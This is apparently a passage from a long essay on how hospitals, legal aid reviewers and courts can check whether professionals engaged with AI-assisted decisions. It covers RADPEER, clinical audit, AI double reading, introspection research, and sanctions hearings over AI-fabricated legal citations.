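Planted errors and first-judgement records work best where somebody knows the right answer, and a hospital has to arrange them in advance. Peer review and clinical audit instead use ordinary decisions that have already taken effect, so nobody has to attach a false flag to a patient's scan. In peer review, a member of the same profession assesses somebody's decisions, so a lawyer can review a colleague's advice even on a question that no test will ever settle. In clinical audit, a department compares the care it has given with an explicit standard, corrects what fell short and measures again. But the reviewer sees the decision only afterwards, and usually has only the file as evidence.

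### RADPEER scores

The leading system of peer review in American radiology is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology, or ACR, has run since the early 2000s. When a radiologist reads a new scan and the patient has an earlier one of the same area, she looks back at the earlier report and scores it:

- 1 means that she agrees with it.
- 2 means that she disagrees, but the miss is understandable.
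- 3 means that she disagrees, and radiologists should get this right most of the time.

For a 2 or a 3, she can add whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically.

Suppose software flags a blocked artery in March and a radiologist signs a report that agrees. When the patient has another scan in September, a colleague reviews the March images, sees the blockage and enters a RADPEER score of 1, for agreement. The colleague would have entered the same score if the first radiologist had copied the flag without opening the scan, because RADPEER scores only whether the conclusions match. A score of 3, which marks a disagreement, is ambiguous too. The radiologist may have accepted a false flag without checking it, or she may have studied the scan and misread it.

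Reviewers also disagree about which reports deserve criticism. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialist radiologists scored the same 25 cases, all of them from a hospital's database of discrepancies. In 20 of the cases, they disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.11:

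κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. RADPEER had four scores at the time, and merging them into two groups, 1–2 and 3–4, raised kappa only to 0.20.

A hospital that reports only how often reviewers agree can easily miss this problem. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of reports. Even if they chose at random which ones to fault, they would agree on 90.5%. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is about 0.16, and each reviewer faults only one in five of the reports that the other faults.

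### How often reviewers record a disagreement

The number of recorded disagreements depends heavily on who reviews and how. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* compares its pilot with earlier RADPEER research and cites one institution where some radiologists never gave a score of 2, while others gave it to as many as 7.3% of reports.

*Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* describes 24 radiologists who first entered peer reviews on the RADPEER website and later did them when randomly prompted by their image-viewing software, with the original radiologist's name removed. The rate of significant discrepancies they recorded rose almost fivefold, according to Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies*. The rise probably reflects the change in reviewing rather than a decline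 in their colleagues' work. The researchers suggested that it happened because reviewing took fewer clicks, reviewers could no longer choose their cases, and they did not know whose work they were judging.

Groups and outside reviewers tend to record more disagreements. Radiology Business reports that radiologists at a Boston hospital reviewed over 11,000 studies in groups and reached a joint verdict on each. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), the reviewers came from outside the departments. Radiology Business also describes liver and cancer doctors grading the radiology reports on 301 scans at a tumour board, a meeting where several specialties plan cancer treatment.

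| Reviewers | What they recorded | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues, in earlier RADPEER research | Any disagreement | 2.9–4.4% |
| Colleagues, in the workstation pilot | Any disagreement | 0.7% |
| The 24 radiologists, on the website | Significant disagreement | 0.19% |
| The same 24, with random and anonymous cases | Significant disagreement | 0.93% |
| Groups of colleagues in Boston | "Report should change" | 2.7% |
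| External reviewers | Significant error | 3–4% |
| Doctors at the tumour board | Any disagreement | 30% |
| Doctors at the tumour board | Major disagreement | 11% |

These rates are not directly comparable because the definitions differ and tumour boards discuss complicated patients. The organisation behind the external reviews offers them as a service, so it has an interest in finding that internal review misses errors. But the 24 radiologists used the same scale before and after the change, so a low rate of disagreement may simply mean that reviewing is awkward or reviewers are being kind.

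### From scores to discussion

*Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder and colleagues, 2020), the report of a summit on the subject, concludes that after nearly 20 years nobody had shown that scoring validly measured radiologists' performance or had a meaningful effect on it. It recommends peer learning, in which radiologists review one another's work as a group, give feedback and learn from mistakes without grading anyone.

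*Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes how one abdominal imaging department does this. Radiologists and trainees submit cases, some required and some voluntary, and a committee discusses them every month. The process is meant to be educational and non-punitive. ACR's *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement* reports that peer learning has spread widely in the United States. ACR's *RADPEER* announced a replacement system for summer 2026 that combines peer learning with conventional review.

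Peer learning may reveal more about reasoning than a score can. A radiologist might admit at a meeting that she followed an AI flag without opening last year's scan. But she is more likely to admit this if nobody will use it against her, so a patient or an inspector will probably never hear about it.

### Double reading

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram before anyone acts on it. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a joint discussion settles it.

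Agreement between two readers is stronger evidence that both engaged with the case when they agree on an unusual finding. Most mammograms are normal, so a reader who enters "normal" every time without looking will usually agree with a careful colleague. But if both independently mark the same small shadow, both almost certainly looked.

The second reader's agreement is much weaker evidence if she can see the first reader's marks. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists first marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 cases and could accept, dismiss or add marks. For each case, the researchers randomized whether the marks came from the AI or a human, and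 whether the second reader knew which. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists' marks.

Second readers corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had made the marks, and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). The paper's abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the percentages combine cases with AI and human first readers, so they don't establish that.

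A separate analysis compared first readings that were equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15), mainly because second readers rejected more of the AI's false alarms. Before the study, all the second readers had received a summary of how well the AI performed and how it tended to fail, which may have made them sceptical.

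This scepticism did not make up for the AI's weaker performance. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one. The researchers had set the AI to find about as many cancers as the human first readers, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. Second readers rejected 63% of the false alarms caused by large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those caused by benign masses.

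In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. These radiologists did not simply accept the AI's output, and they may have thought hard about each mark before reaching the wrong conclusion. In another 32 readings, both readers missed the cancer.

More than a third of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the second readers may have been unusually alert. The AI's manufacturer also took part in the research. Still, the second readers behaved differently when they knew the source of the marks, although the marks looked identical. An auditor could likewise be stricter or more lenient with a report because she knows an AI was involved.

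### Peer review of legal aid files

A lawyer's file often contains more of the reasoning than a radiology report. In England and Wales, the Legal Aid Agency pays firms and charities to advise people who cannot afford a lawyer, and it uses independent peer reviewers to check the quality of the work. These reviewers are experienced lawyers in the same field. They read a sample of a provider's files and assess whether the lawyers obtained the relevant facts, gave correct and clear advice, and did the work each case needed. They then give the provider an overall grade:

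| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excellence |
| 2 | Competence Plus |
| 3 | Threshold Competence |
| 4 | Below Competence |
| 5 | Failure in Performance |

A provider needs at least a 3 to meet the agency's standard.

Suppose a tenant asks a solicitor for help with a damp flat, and the solicitor has a chatbot draft the letter of advice. The advice depends on when the tenant first reported the damp. A peer reviewer can compare the letter with the rest of the file. If the solicitor's notes show that she asked for this date, and the letter deals with the tenant's answer, the reviewer has some evidence that she understood what mattered. If the letter relies on a date that appears nowhere else in the file, the reviewer has reason to ask where it came from. The comparison can reveal that a solicitor never checked the letter, even if the letter is correct.

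The comparison works only if the notes come from a source other than the chatbot. An automatic transcript of the meeting would still show whether the solicitor asked the question. But if she gave the chatbot a few keywords and had it write both the notes and the letter, the two would match however little she had thought about the case.

### The clinical audit cycle

Peer reviewers rely partly on their own sense of good work, whereas clinical audit begins by writing the standard down. A stroke service might go through the cycle like this:

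1. It sets a standard: 95% of patients with a suspected stroke should have a brain scan within an hour of arrival.
2. It draws a sample of 100 recent patients.
3. It compares their care with the standard and finds that 82 had a scan in time.
4. It makes a change, such as having ambulance crews alert the scanner staff directly.
5. Three months later, it measures again with 100 new patients.

A service that stops after the third step has found a problem but hasn't learned whether it can fix it. The second measurement shows whether care improved, though something other than the change, such as a quieter season, may have helped.

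Auditors can check that standard with timestamps alone, but to audit reasoning they need a standard for the reasons professionals record and a reviewer who can compare those reasons with the case.

### An audit of AI-assisted reports

In an invented department, radiologists signed 5,000 AI-assisted reports on possible blocked arteries in six months. They agreed with the AI in 4,700 cases and overrode it in 300. The department could audit them as follows:

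1. It sets the standard. Each report must give at least one ground that a reader can find in the case, must not rely on anything the case contradicts, and must address any important feature that points the other way.
2. It randomly selects 150 agreements and 50 overrides. A random sample of 200 from all the reports would contain only about 12 overrides, and a sample of overrides alone would miss rubber-stamping, which mostly produces agreements.
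3. A reviewer from another hospital receives the scan, any earlier scans and the referral, exactly as they were when the radiologist signed. She does not see the AI's output, the report, the radiologist's name or what later happened to the patient. She writes down her own conclusion and the features that support it or count against it.
4. She then reads the report, with any mention of the AI removed, and checks each stated ground against the case.
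5. Somebody else compares those grounds with the stored AI output, to see which ones the radiologist could have copied, and adds the results of later tests.

Some of the findings would be evidence of engagement and others only of accuracy:

| Finding | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| The report agrees with both the AI and the reviewer | Good evidence | Very little evidence |
| A later test confirms the conclusion | Strong evidence | Very little evidence |
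| The report cites a real feature that the AI's output did not mention | Some evidence | Strong evidence |
| The report explains why a contrary feature does not change the conclusion | Some evidence | Strong evidence |
| The report repeats an AI mistake that the scan plainly contradicts | Evidence of an error | Evidence against |
| An override cites a feature that the reviewer can find | Depends on later tests | Strong evidence, even if the override was wrong |
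| The report is correct but gives no grounds | Good evidence | Very little either way |

A remark that was not in the AI's output is stronger evidence that the radiologist engaged with the case once a reviewer has confirmed it, because a stock phrase may not fit the patient. Suppose 90% of engaged radiologists and 10% of unengaged ones write a remark that the reviewer can confirm on the scan. If 70% of reports have an engaged author, a confirmed remark raises the probability that the author was engaged from 70% to about 95%.

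Suppose the audit of the 150 agreements produced these results:

- 75 reports gave a ground of their own, and the reviewer confirmed it.
- 45 gave only correct grounds that were also in the AI's output.
- 30 failed the standard, for example by ignoring a contrary feature or citing something that was not on the scan.

The 45 reports in the middle are ambiguous because a radiologist who checked every ground and one who copied them could have written the same text. The failure rate among agreements is 20% (95% confidence interval about 14% to 27%). If 5 of the 50 overrides also failed, the estimated failure rate for all 5,000 reports is 0.94 × 20% + 0.06 × 10%, or 19.4%. The weights are needed because overrides make up a much larger share of the sample than of ordinary work.

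If most of the 30 failures involved an earlier scan that the radiologist had ignored, the department could make earlier scans open automatically beside the flag. If 15 of 150 agreements then failed the next audit, the failure rate would have dropped by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18. But by then the radiologists would know what the auditors look for, so some of the improvement could come from writing fuller reports rather than reading scans more closely.

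### Software as a second reader

The audit above would take a lot of a reviewer's time. A department could save some of it by having software choose which reports to check. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this on past cases from two Dutch hospitals. An AI system analysed chest X-rays and compared its findings with radiologists' signed reports. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed the discrepancies and selected cases for a radiologist at each hospital to check.

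| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Analysed by the AI | 25,104 |
| AI found a discrepancy with the report | 5,289 (21.1%) |
| Company's radiologist judged it a clinically relevant miss | 47 |
| Hospital's radiologist agreed | 35 |

The 35 misses were 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. One patient with ovarian cancer had an X-ray originally reported as normal. The AI marked a spot in the right lung, and a CT scan confirmed that the cancer had spread there.

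The system found some important errors, but we can't judge the radiologists' overall accuracy from the 35 misses. Nobody reviewed the 19,815 X-rays without a discrepancy, so the radiologists and the AI may have both missed other findings. The system also looked only for findings that a report left out, so it would not have flagged a report that described a nodule but wrongly called it harmless.

Most of the 5,289 discrepancies were false alarms or clinically irrelevant, so it would be a mistake to treat them as signs of inattention, either. Topff and colleagues checked 529 of the reports and found that 94 used general phrases such as "known extensive disease", which can cause the software to wrongly flag a missed finding. A radiologist who knows that a patient's condition has not changed may reasonably write very little.

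The company's radiologist averaged about three seconds per discrepancy, with the AI's finding on the screen. Topff and colleagues explain that most were instantly recognisable as false. That is plausible, but someone who dismissed nearly everything out of habit could leave a similar log. To rule this out, another radiologist would have to review a random sample of the dismissed cases.

### Continuous assurance

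*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes monitoring AI systems continuously instead of auditing them occasionally. Automatic checks would look for changes in the patients, the data and the software's accuracy. For example, a hospital would review the system if its AUC, a standard measure of how well it separates patients with a condition from those without it, fell by more than 5%. Depending on the severity, the hospital would investigate, recalibrate the software or return to an earlier version. Al-Horani and Tadesse also recommend tamper-proof logs, simulated failures and direct observation of how clinicians use the system.

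Some of the proposed measures track how often clinicians override the AI, how long they take to respond, and whether their disagreements with it cluster in particular kinds of case. Al-Horani and Tadesse mainly treat these as early warnings of problems with the software. If overrides suddenly become common on images from a new scanner, the AI may be misreading those images. The same pattern is modest evidence that the radiologists are paying attention, because radiologists who approved everything would never override the AI.

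A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, since the AI may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. The framework also calls for "reasoning traceability", by which it means reconstructing how the AI reached its recommendation. A hospital could therefore monitor its software thoroughly and still know little about how its doctors use the recommendations. Nobody has yet validated the framework in practice, and Al-Horani and Tadesse warn that it could be expensive and cause audit fatigue.

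### Hindsight, leniency and shared AI

A reviewer who knows that a patient later had a large tumour may find it hard to believe that anyone could have missed it when it was small. RADPEER is open to this problem because the reviewer has a newer scan in front of her. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes a partial remedy. Reviewers first assessed old scans without knowing which patients had later developed cancer. One of them saw the original reports and the location of each tumour only afterwards, and then scored the reports on the RADPEER scale. A hospital that sends out cases that led to complaints also needs to mix them with ordinary ones, because otherwise the reviewer can guess that something went wrong.

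Reviewers may also go easy on colleagues. *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*, by Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues, reports a 2018 survey of RADPEER users. According to Radiology Business, respondents often thought radiologists underreported errors because they feared offending others or being punished. Hospitals can remove names and use outside reviewers, but in a small specialty a reviewer may still recognise a colleague's writing style.

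Reviewers who use the same AI are a more serious problem, because their agreement can make a bad audit result look good. Suppose radiologists in a department have accepted 40 wrong AI outputs among 1,000 cases. A reviewer who works without the AI notices 32 of these errors (80%). Another reviewer looks at the AI's output first and, as a result, drops half of the objections she would otherwise have raised, so she notices only 16. The department's recorded error rate is 3.2% with the first reviewer and 1.6% with the second, although its work is the same.

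Software that checks reports can fail in the same way. If the radiologists in the Dutch hospitals had copied their findings from the same AI, the later comparison would have found almost no discrepancies, even on X-rays the AI had misread. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check advice it wrote takes a similar risk.

Hiding the AI's output from the reviewer keeps it from influencing her directly. But a radiologist who has used the software for years may have learned to look where it usually puts its flags, and a competing product may have been trained on similar scans and make similar mistakes. Later operations, tissue samples and follow-up scans are better checks because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the original image. Law often has no such check, so a reviewer should at least read the statute and the cited cases herself.

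### From a department to a single decision

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which involves looking for patterns across many cases so that an organisation can prevent future harm. Audit is mostly suited to systemic oversight. The invented department learned from its audit that about one in five of its AI-assisted reports fell short, and it had enough cases to identify a likely cause.

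As with planted errors, the department learned much less about each radiologist. If one of them had three failures in 15 agreements, the 95% confidence interval for her failure rate would run from about 4% to 48%. That result would be a reason to look at more of her reports, but not to judge her.

For a patient whose scan was among the 4,800 that nobody reviewed, the audit gives only a starting probability, which other records of his case could raise or lower. Half of the sampled agreements contained good evidence of engagement, and another 30% were ambiguous. If anywhere from none to all of the ambiguous reports came from engaged radiologists, and all the failures came from unengaged ones, the probability that an engaged radiologist wrote his report would be between about 50% and 80%.

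A reviewer could examine that patient's report in the same way as the sampled ones. If the reviewer confirmed a ground that was missing from the AI's output, that would be strong evidence about this decision, whatever the department's average. But the patient might never see the result. According to ACR, RADPEER reports are privileged and confidential under Virginia law, and the college does not know which radiologist each identification number belongs to. This confidentiality may make reviews more honest, but a patient who wants to know whether anyone thought about his scan will usually have to rely on the report itself or ask the radiologist.

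## Do stated reasons show understanding?

A radiologist who is asked why she reported a blocked artery can probably give a sensible answer, such as that the vessel stops abruptly and a blockage there would explain the patient's weak arm. Her answer is evidence that she reasoned through the decision only if she would have struggled to give it after simply accepting the software's flag. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people's accounts of their own decisions are this informative. Software can now also write reasons on request, so the reasons she gives may not be her own.

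### Do people know why they decided?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

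They also discuss an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless one.

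In the study most like an AI-assisted decision, 60 students guessed how people would behave on average in three experiments. Some first learned what one randomly chosen person had done. This example strongly influenced some of the estimates and had no effect on others, yet the students reported relying on it moderately every time. A radiologist who says she gave the AI's flag "some weight" may likewise be describing how much weight people usually give such flags.

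According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their decisions using everyday theories of cause and effect. Their explanations are accurate when the real influence was noticeable and seems a plausible cause. By that standard, a radiologist should be better at recognizing that a bright flag on her screen influenced her than shoppers were at recognizing the influence of the order in which stockings were displayed. She may still not want to admit that the flag persuaded her.

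Critics have disputed both the evidence and its interpretation. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), by John Adair and Barry Spinner, calls the review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked about the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the knit of each pair without knowing that the order of the pairs affected the comparison.

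Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people often do know how they chose. In three of their five studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as kitchen quality or plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the same weights from the choices themselves. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.)

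People who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money for accuracy, described the participant's decision process less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. But the nine attributes were on the screen and participants knew that they were choosing between them, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think about position. A radiologist may therefore be right about which features of the scan she weighed but wrong about how much the flag affected her reading of them.

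### Defending a choice that one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested people's explanations with a card trick. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he secretly handed them the other photograph instead.

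Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who later said they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Most explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some cited features that only that face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no differences between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006), a computer analysis of the wording found very few differences. A listener would have had little chance of telling from an explanation whether the speaker had made the choice they were explaining.

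Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. A larger problem is that choosing the more attractive of two strangers takes seconds and matters little. Hall and Johansson studied something closer to professional judgement in a 2012 experiment on moral opinions, using a trick questionnaire that reversed the meaning of statements people had just rated. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

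Software that drafts documents could cause such a swap by accident. For example, a doctor tells a patient that they might consider stopping a medicine, but the draft note records a decision to stop it. The doctor may sign the note and later defend the decision as her own. The experiments suggest that her sincerity and confidence would be poor evidence that she had made it.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

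One reply is that reasons don't have to describe how someone reached a decision. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he waited for a hunch about who should win and worked out the legal reasons afterwards. If those reasons are sound, the losing side has been treated according to law, wherever the hunch came from. On this view, a written judgment is an argument for the result, and an appeal court can assess the argument without knowing anything about the judge's psychology.

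This seems right about whether the decision should stand. But process accountability requires a judge to justify how he decided, and good arguments on paper are not enough for that, because someone else could have supplied them after he signed. He must also have examined the arguments before deciding, and been willing to change the result if they failed. Hutcheson could meet this requirement by dropping any hunch he could not justify, but a judge who signs whatever reasons come with the draft does not meet it, even if those reasons are better than Hutcheson's.

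Accountability mainly requires a justification and evidence that the decision depended on it. It does not usually require an accurate account of how the idea first occurred to someone, which people are often poor at giving.

The real cause of a decision matters more when the affected person is entitled to challenge it. Suppose a judge refuses bail because of a software risk score but cites the defendant's weak ties to the area. The stated reason might be good enough by itself, but the defendant has lost the chance to show that the score was based on somebody else's criminal record. The judge may not know how much the score influenced her, but she knows she saw it, and a log can confirm that. A duty to disclose the score is therefore easier to enforce than a duty to describe its influence.

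### When software writes the reasons

Until recently, a detailed set of reasons at least showed that a person had thought of them, even if the signer had copied them. A chatbot can now write a legal argument, or the reasons for a court order, faster than a judge can read them. Having AI write their reasons has become a more routine part of work for doctors than for judges.

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Britain's National Health Service lists 24 suppliers on its registry of these products, according to *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026). Early studies suggest that scribes can save doctors time and let them pay more attention to the patient. But Preston and colleagues argue that scribes change doctors' work rather than remove it, because doctors now have to check the note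 instead of composing it.

Writing a note can be part of reasoning about the patient. A doctor who has seen a man with chest pain may think he has strained a muscle. As she writes this down, she has to say why it isn't his heart, and might realise she never asked whether the pain comes on when he climbs stairs. A scribe could write a neat paragraph about a muscle strain without her ever facing that question. Preston and colleagues are particularly concerned about trainees, who learn to set out their reasoning partly by writing notes.

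Checking the draft note is difficult because the doctor often has to do it from memory, after the patient has left and sometimes after several similar appointments. She may notice an invented symptom, but a missing one is harder to spot because nothing on the page indicates it. The draft may also record something she only considered as something she and the patient agreed. Colleagues who later rely on the note are even less able to spot this change because they were not in the room.

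Preston and colleagues' article is a viewpoint that draws on emerging studies, and they do not measure how often doctors miss such errors. They cite evidence that doctors use clinical judgement about accuracy, completeness and emphasis when they edit AI-drafted notes. A doctor can therefore engage with a case through editing, but the finished note looks much the same whether or not she did.

A record of how the note was generated would help, but Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) report in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* that no established standards exist for audit trails of clinical note generation. The doctor is responsible for the final text but may lack the time and training to check it properly. One of the paper's five authors works for Suki, which sells ambient scribes, so the admission does not come only from the technology's critics.

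To find out what a doctor contributed to a note, an inspector would need the recording or transcript, the draft as she first saw it, and her changes. But patients may be less willing to discuss drug use or a failing marriage if a recording stays on file, and Preston and colleagues note that recording may already discourage such disclosures.

Even that record would show only where the words came from. Ye, writing about academic peer review, accepts that a reviewer may use a criticism written by a model if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. So the doctor could have thought carefully about a sentence she left unchanged, or typed one herself that she had read in a chatbot window. Ye also warns that people may move to private tools if they expect a trace of AI use to count against them. Journalists in a Chinese study that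 Ye cites often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy.

Preston and colleagues suggest that software could leave clinically significant judgements for the doctor to write. The scribe might record the patient's symptoms, for example, but leave the diagnosis and the reasons for it blank. This would restore some of the thinking that goes into a note, but it would be weaker as proof of that thinking, because a doctor in a hurry can use another chatbot to fill in the blanks.

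### Understanding as a set of abilities

If the text no longer shows who did the thinking, one can ask what the signer can do with it. The philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding suits this purpose. She developed it for moral questions in a 2009 article and later extended it beyond morality to understanding why something is so.

Hills distinguishes understanding why from knowing why. If reliable software tells a radiologist that an artery is blocked because the vessel stops abruptly, she may know why the report says "blocked". She understands why only if she can also work with the reason. Let p be the conclusion and q the reason for it. On Hills's account, someone who understands why p can generally:

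- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- draw the conclusion p from q;
- give the right explanation, q, when told that p;
- do the last two for a similar case, with a slightly different conclusion and reason.

The most useful ability for a questioner to test is handling a similar case. A professional who has only memorised "blocked, because the vessel stops abruptly" can repeat it and may even rephrase it convincingly. But if the questioner changes a fact, the professional has to know how the reason supported the conclusion.

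Philosophers disagree about whether the abilities to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions are practical know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, agrees that these abilities are part of understanding why something is so, but denies that they are know-how. A hospital can test for them without settling that dispute.

In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that someone can explain a fact perfectly without grasping how it should affect what they do. His example is a nutritionist who can explain how undercooked chicken made his partner ill but doesn't see her illness as a reason to look after her. Similarly, a doctor could explain exactly why an operation is risky for a frail patient and never consider whether the risk is a reason to recommend against it. A questioner should therefore ask what follows from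 the conclusion as well as what supports it.

Dishaw also points out that nobody can understand why a claim is true if the claim is false. In another of his examples, a journalist thinks carefully about whether to tell her family that she is going somewhere dangerous. She weighs their worry and the wrongness of lying, but reaches the wrong answer. Under a strict reading of "understanding why", she fails, although she plainly understood much about her situation. A radiologist who notices the right features but wrongly overrides a flag is in a similar position, and she too deserves credit for engagement.

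### Questions for a radiologist and a judge

Take the radiologist who agreed with a flag on the right side of the brain in a patient with a weak left arm, and a judge whose AI draft dismisses a tenant's claim over a damp flat because she reported the damp too late. These questions follow Hills's account, with Dishaw's addition in the last row:

| What the question tests | Radiologist | Judge |
|---|---|---|
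| Explaining in her own words | What on this scan tells you that the artery is blocked? | Why does a late report defeat this tenant's claim? |
| Drawing the conclusion from the reasons | Here is another scan, without a flag. What does it show? | Here are the lease and the dates from another dispute. Who should win? |
| Handling a changed case | What if last year's scan showed the same gap? | What if the landlord's agent had seen the damp before the tenant reported it? |
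| Seeing what follows | What should the stroke team do now? | Can the tenant still demand repairs? |

A good answer to the radiologist's third question is that the blockage may be old and so might not explain the weakness that began this morning. She would want to look for another cause before anyone tried to remove a clot. The judge might answer that the landlord already knew about the damp, so the date of the tenant's report may no longer matter. She would then need to check whether the law treats the agent's knowledge as the landlord's.

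The questioner should read the AI's output first, because chatbots often list what would change their conclusion, and a professional who has read that list can repeat it. A question about last year's scan tests very little if the output already includes "compare with earlier imaging to exclude an old occlusion". A question about a changed version of the case also tests very little if that version is a standard textbook example.

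Questions can also cover details the software never had. A doctor who used an AI scribe could be asked what worried the patient most or how he walked into the room. If the patient later confirms her answers, she must have been paying attention to him, though not necessarily to the diagnosis.

A hospital can ask its radiologists these questions, but courts protect judges from having to answer them after a ruling. A tentative ruling would let the tenant's lawyer ask about the agent at the hearing, while the judge's answer could still affect the result.

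### Case-based discussion

Medicine already uses this kind of questioning in training. In a case-based discussion, a trainee brings the record of a patient she has treated, and a senior doctor asks about her decisions, often for about 20 minutes including feedback. These discussions are a standard part of postgraduate training in Britain. They developed from chart-stimulated recall, an American method in which an examiner uses a doctor's own notes to ask why she did what she did.

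The senior doctor might begin with the note that a patient with chest pain went home after a normal blood test. He asks the trainee why she chose that test, when she took the sample, and what she would have done if the pain had started only half an hour before the sample. The last question matters because a marker of heart damage can take hours to rise, so an early normal result may be falsely reassuring. A trainee who followed an AI recommendation to discharge the patient may not know this, or may know it but not have thought about it at the time.

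The trainee usually chooses the case herself. That is reasonable for teaching, but it lets her pick one she knows well. A hospital using the method to verify AI-assisted decisions would have to draw cases at random and include routine ones in which the clinician agreed with the AI.

Examiners need many discussions to judge a doctor's general ability, because a doctor who reasons well about one patient may do badly with the next, and some assessors are stricter than others. Differences between patients matter less when checking a single decision, because the discussion is about that decision. The assessor's strictness can still affect the result, so a second assessor could listen to a recording.

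### Lawyers who had to explain their citations

Courts seldom question judges, but they do question lawyers. The best-known hearing about AI was in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a 2019 flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing the airline's request to dismiss the case. Peter LoDuca, a colleague, signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court.

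Several of the cited cases did not exist. When the airline's lawyers could not find them, Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, and they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. Castel questioned both lawyers under oath in June 2023. LoDuca, who had certified a reasonable inquiry by signing the brief, admitted that he had read none of the cases in it. Schwartz had stated in an affidavit that ChatGPT supplemented his research, but he accepted under questioning that his research had consisted of using ChatGPT.

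Judge Castel also went through one of the invented decisions with Schwartz. It began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a claim by a passenger who had missed a flight. Anyone who had read it with the argument in mind would probably have noticed the change. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

The most productive questions in *Mata* were about particular acts, such as whether LoDuca had read a case. They were easy to answer and hard to evade. The hearing revealed much less about whether either lawyer understood the brief's argument, which concerned the deadline for suing an airline and whether bankruptcy had paused it. A lawyer could have understood that argument without checking any citations, or the reverse.

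A hearing in Denver in April 2025 shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Eric Coomer, a former employee of a voting-machine company, was suing the businessman Mike Lindell for defamation, and Lindell's lawyers had filed a brief with nearly 30 defective citations. Judge Nina Wang asked one of them, Christopher Kachouroff, to explain the errors. He repeatedly gave no explanation or suggested that the document might have been a draft. He admitted using AI only when she asked directly whether generative AI had produced the brief. He also admitted that he had not checked the citations himself.

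The lawyers later claimed they had filed the wrong version by mistake. Wang could check this account against emails and other drafts, and she was not persuaded, in part because the supposedly correct version also contained errors. In July 2025 she ordered Kachouroff and his firm to pay $3,000 and a second lawyer, Jennifer DeMaster, to pay another $3,000.

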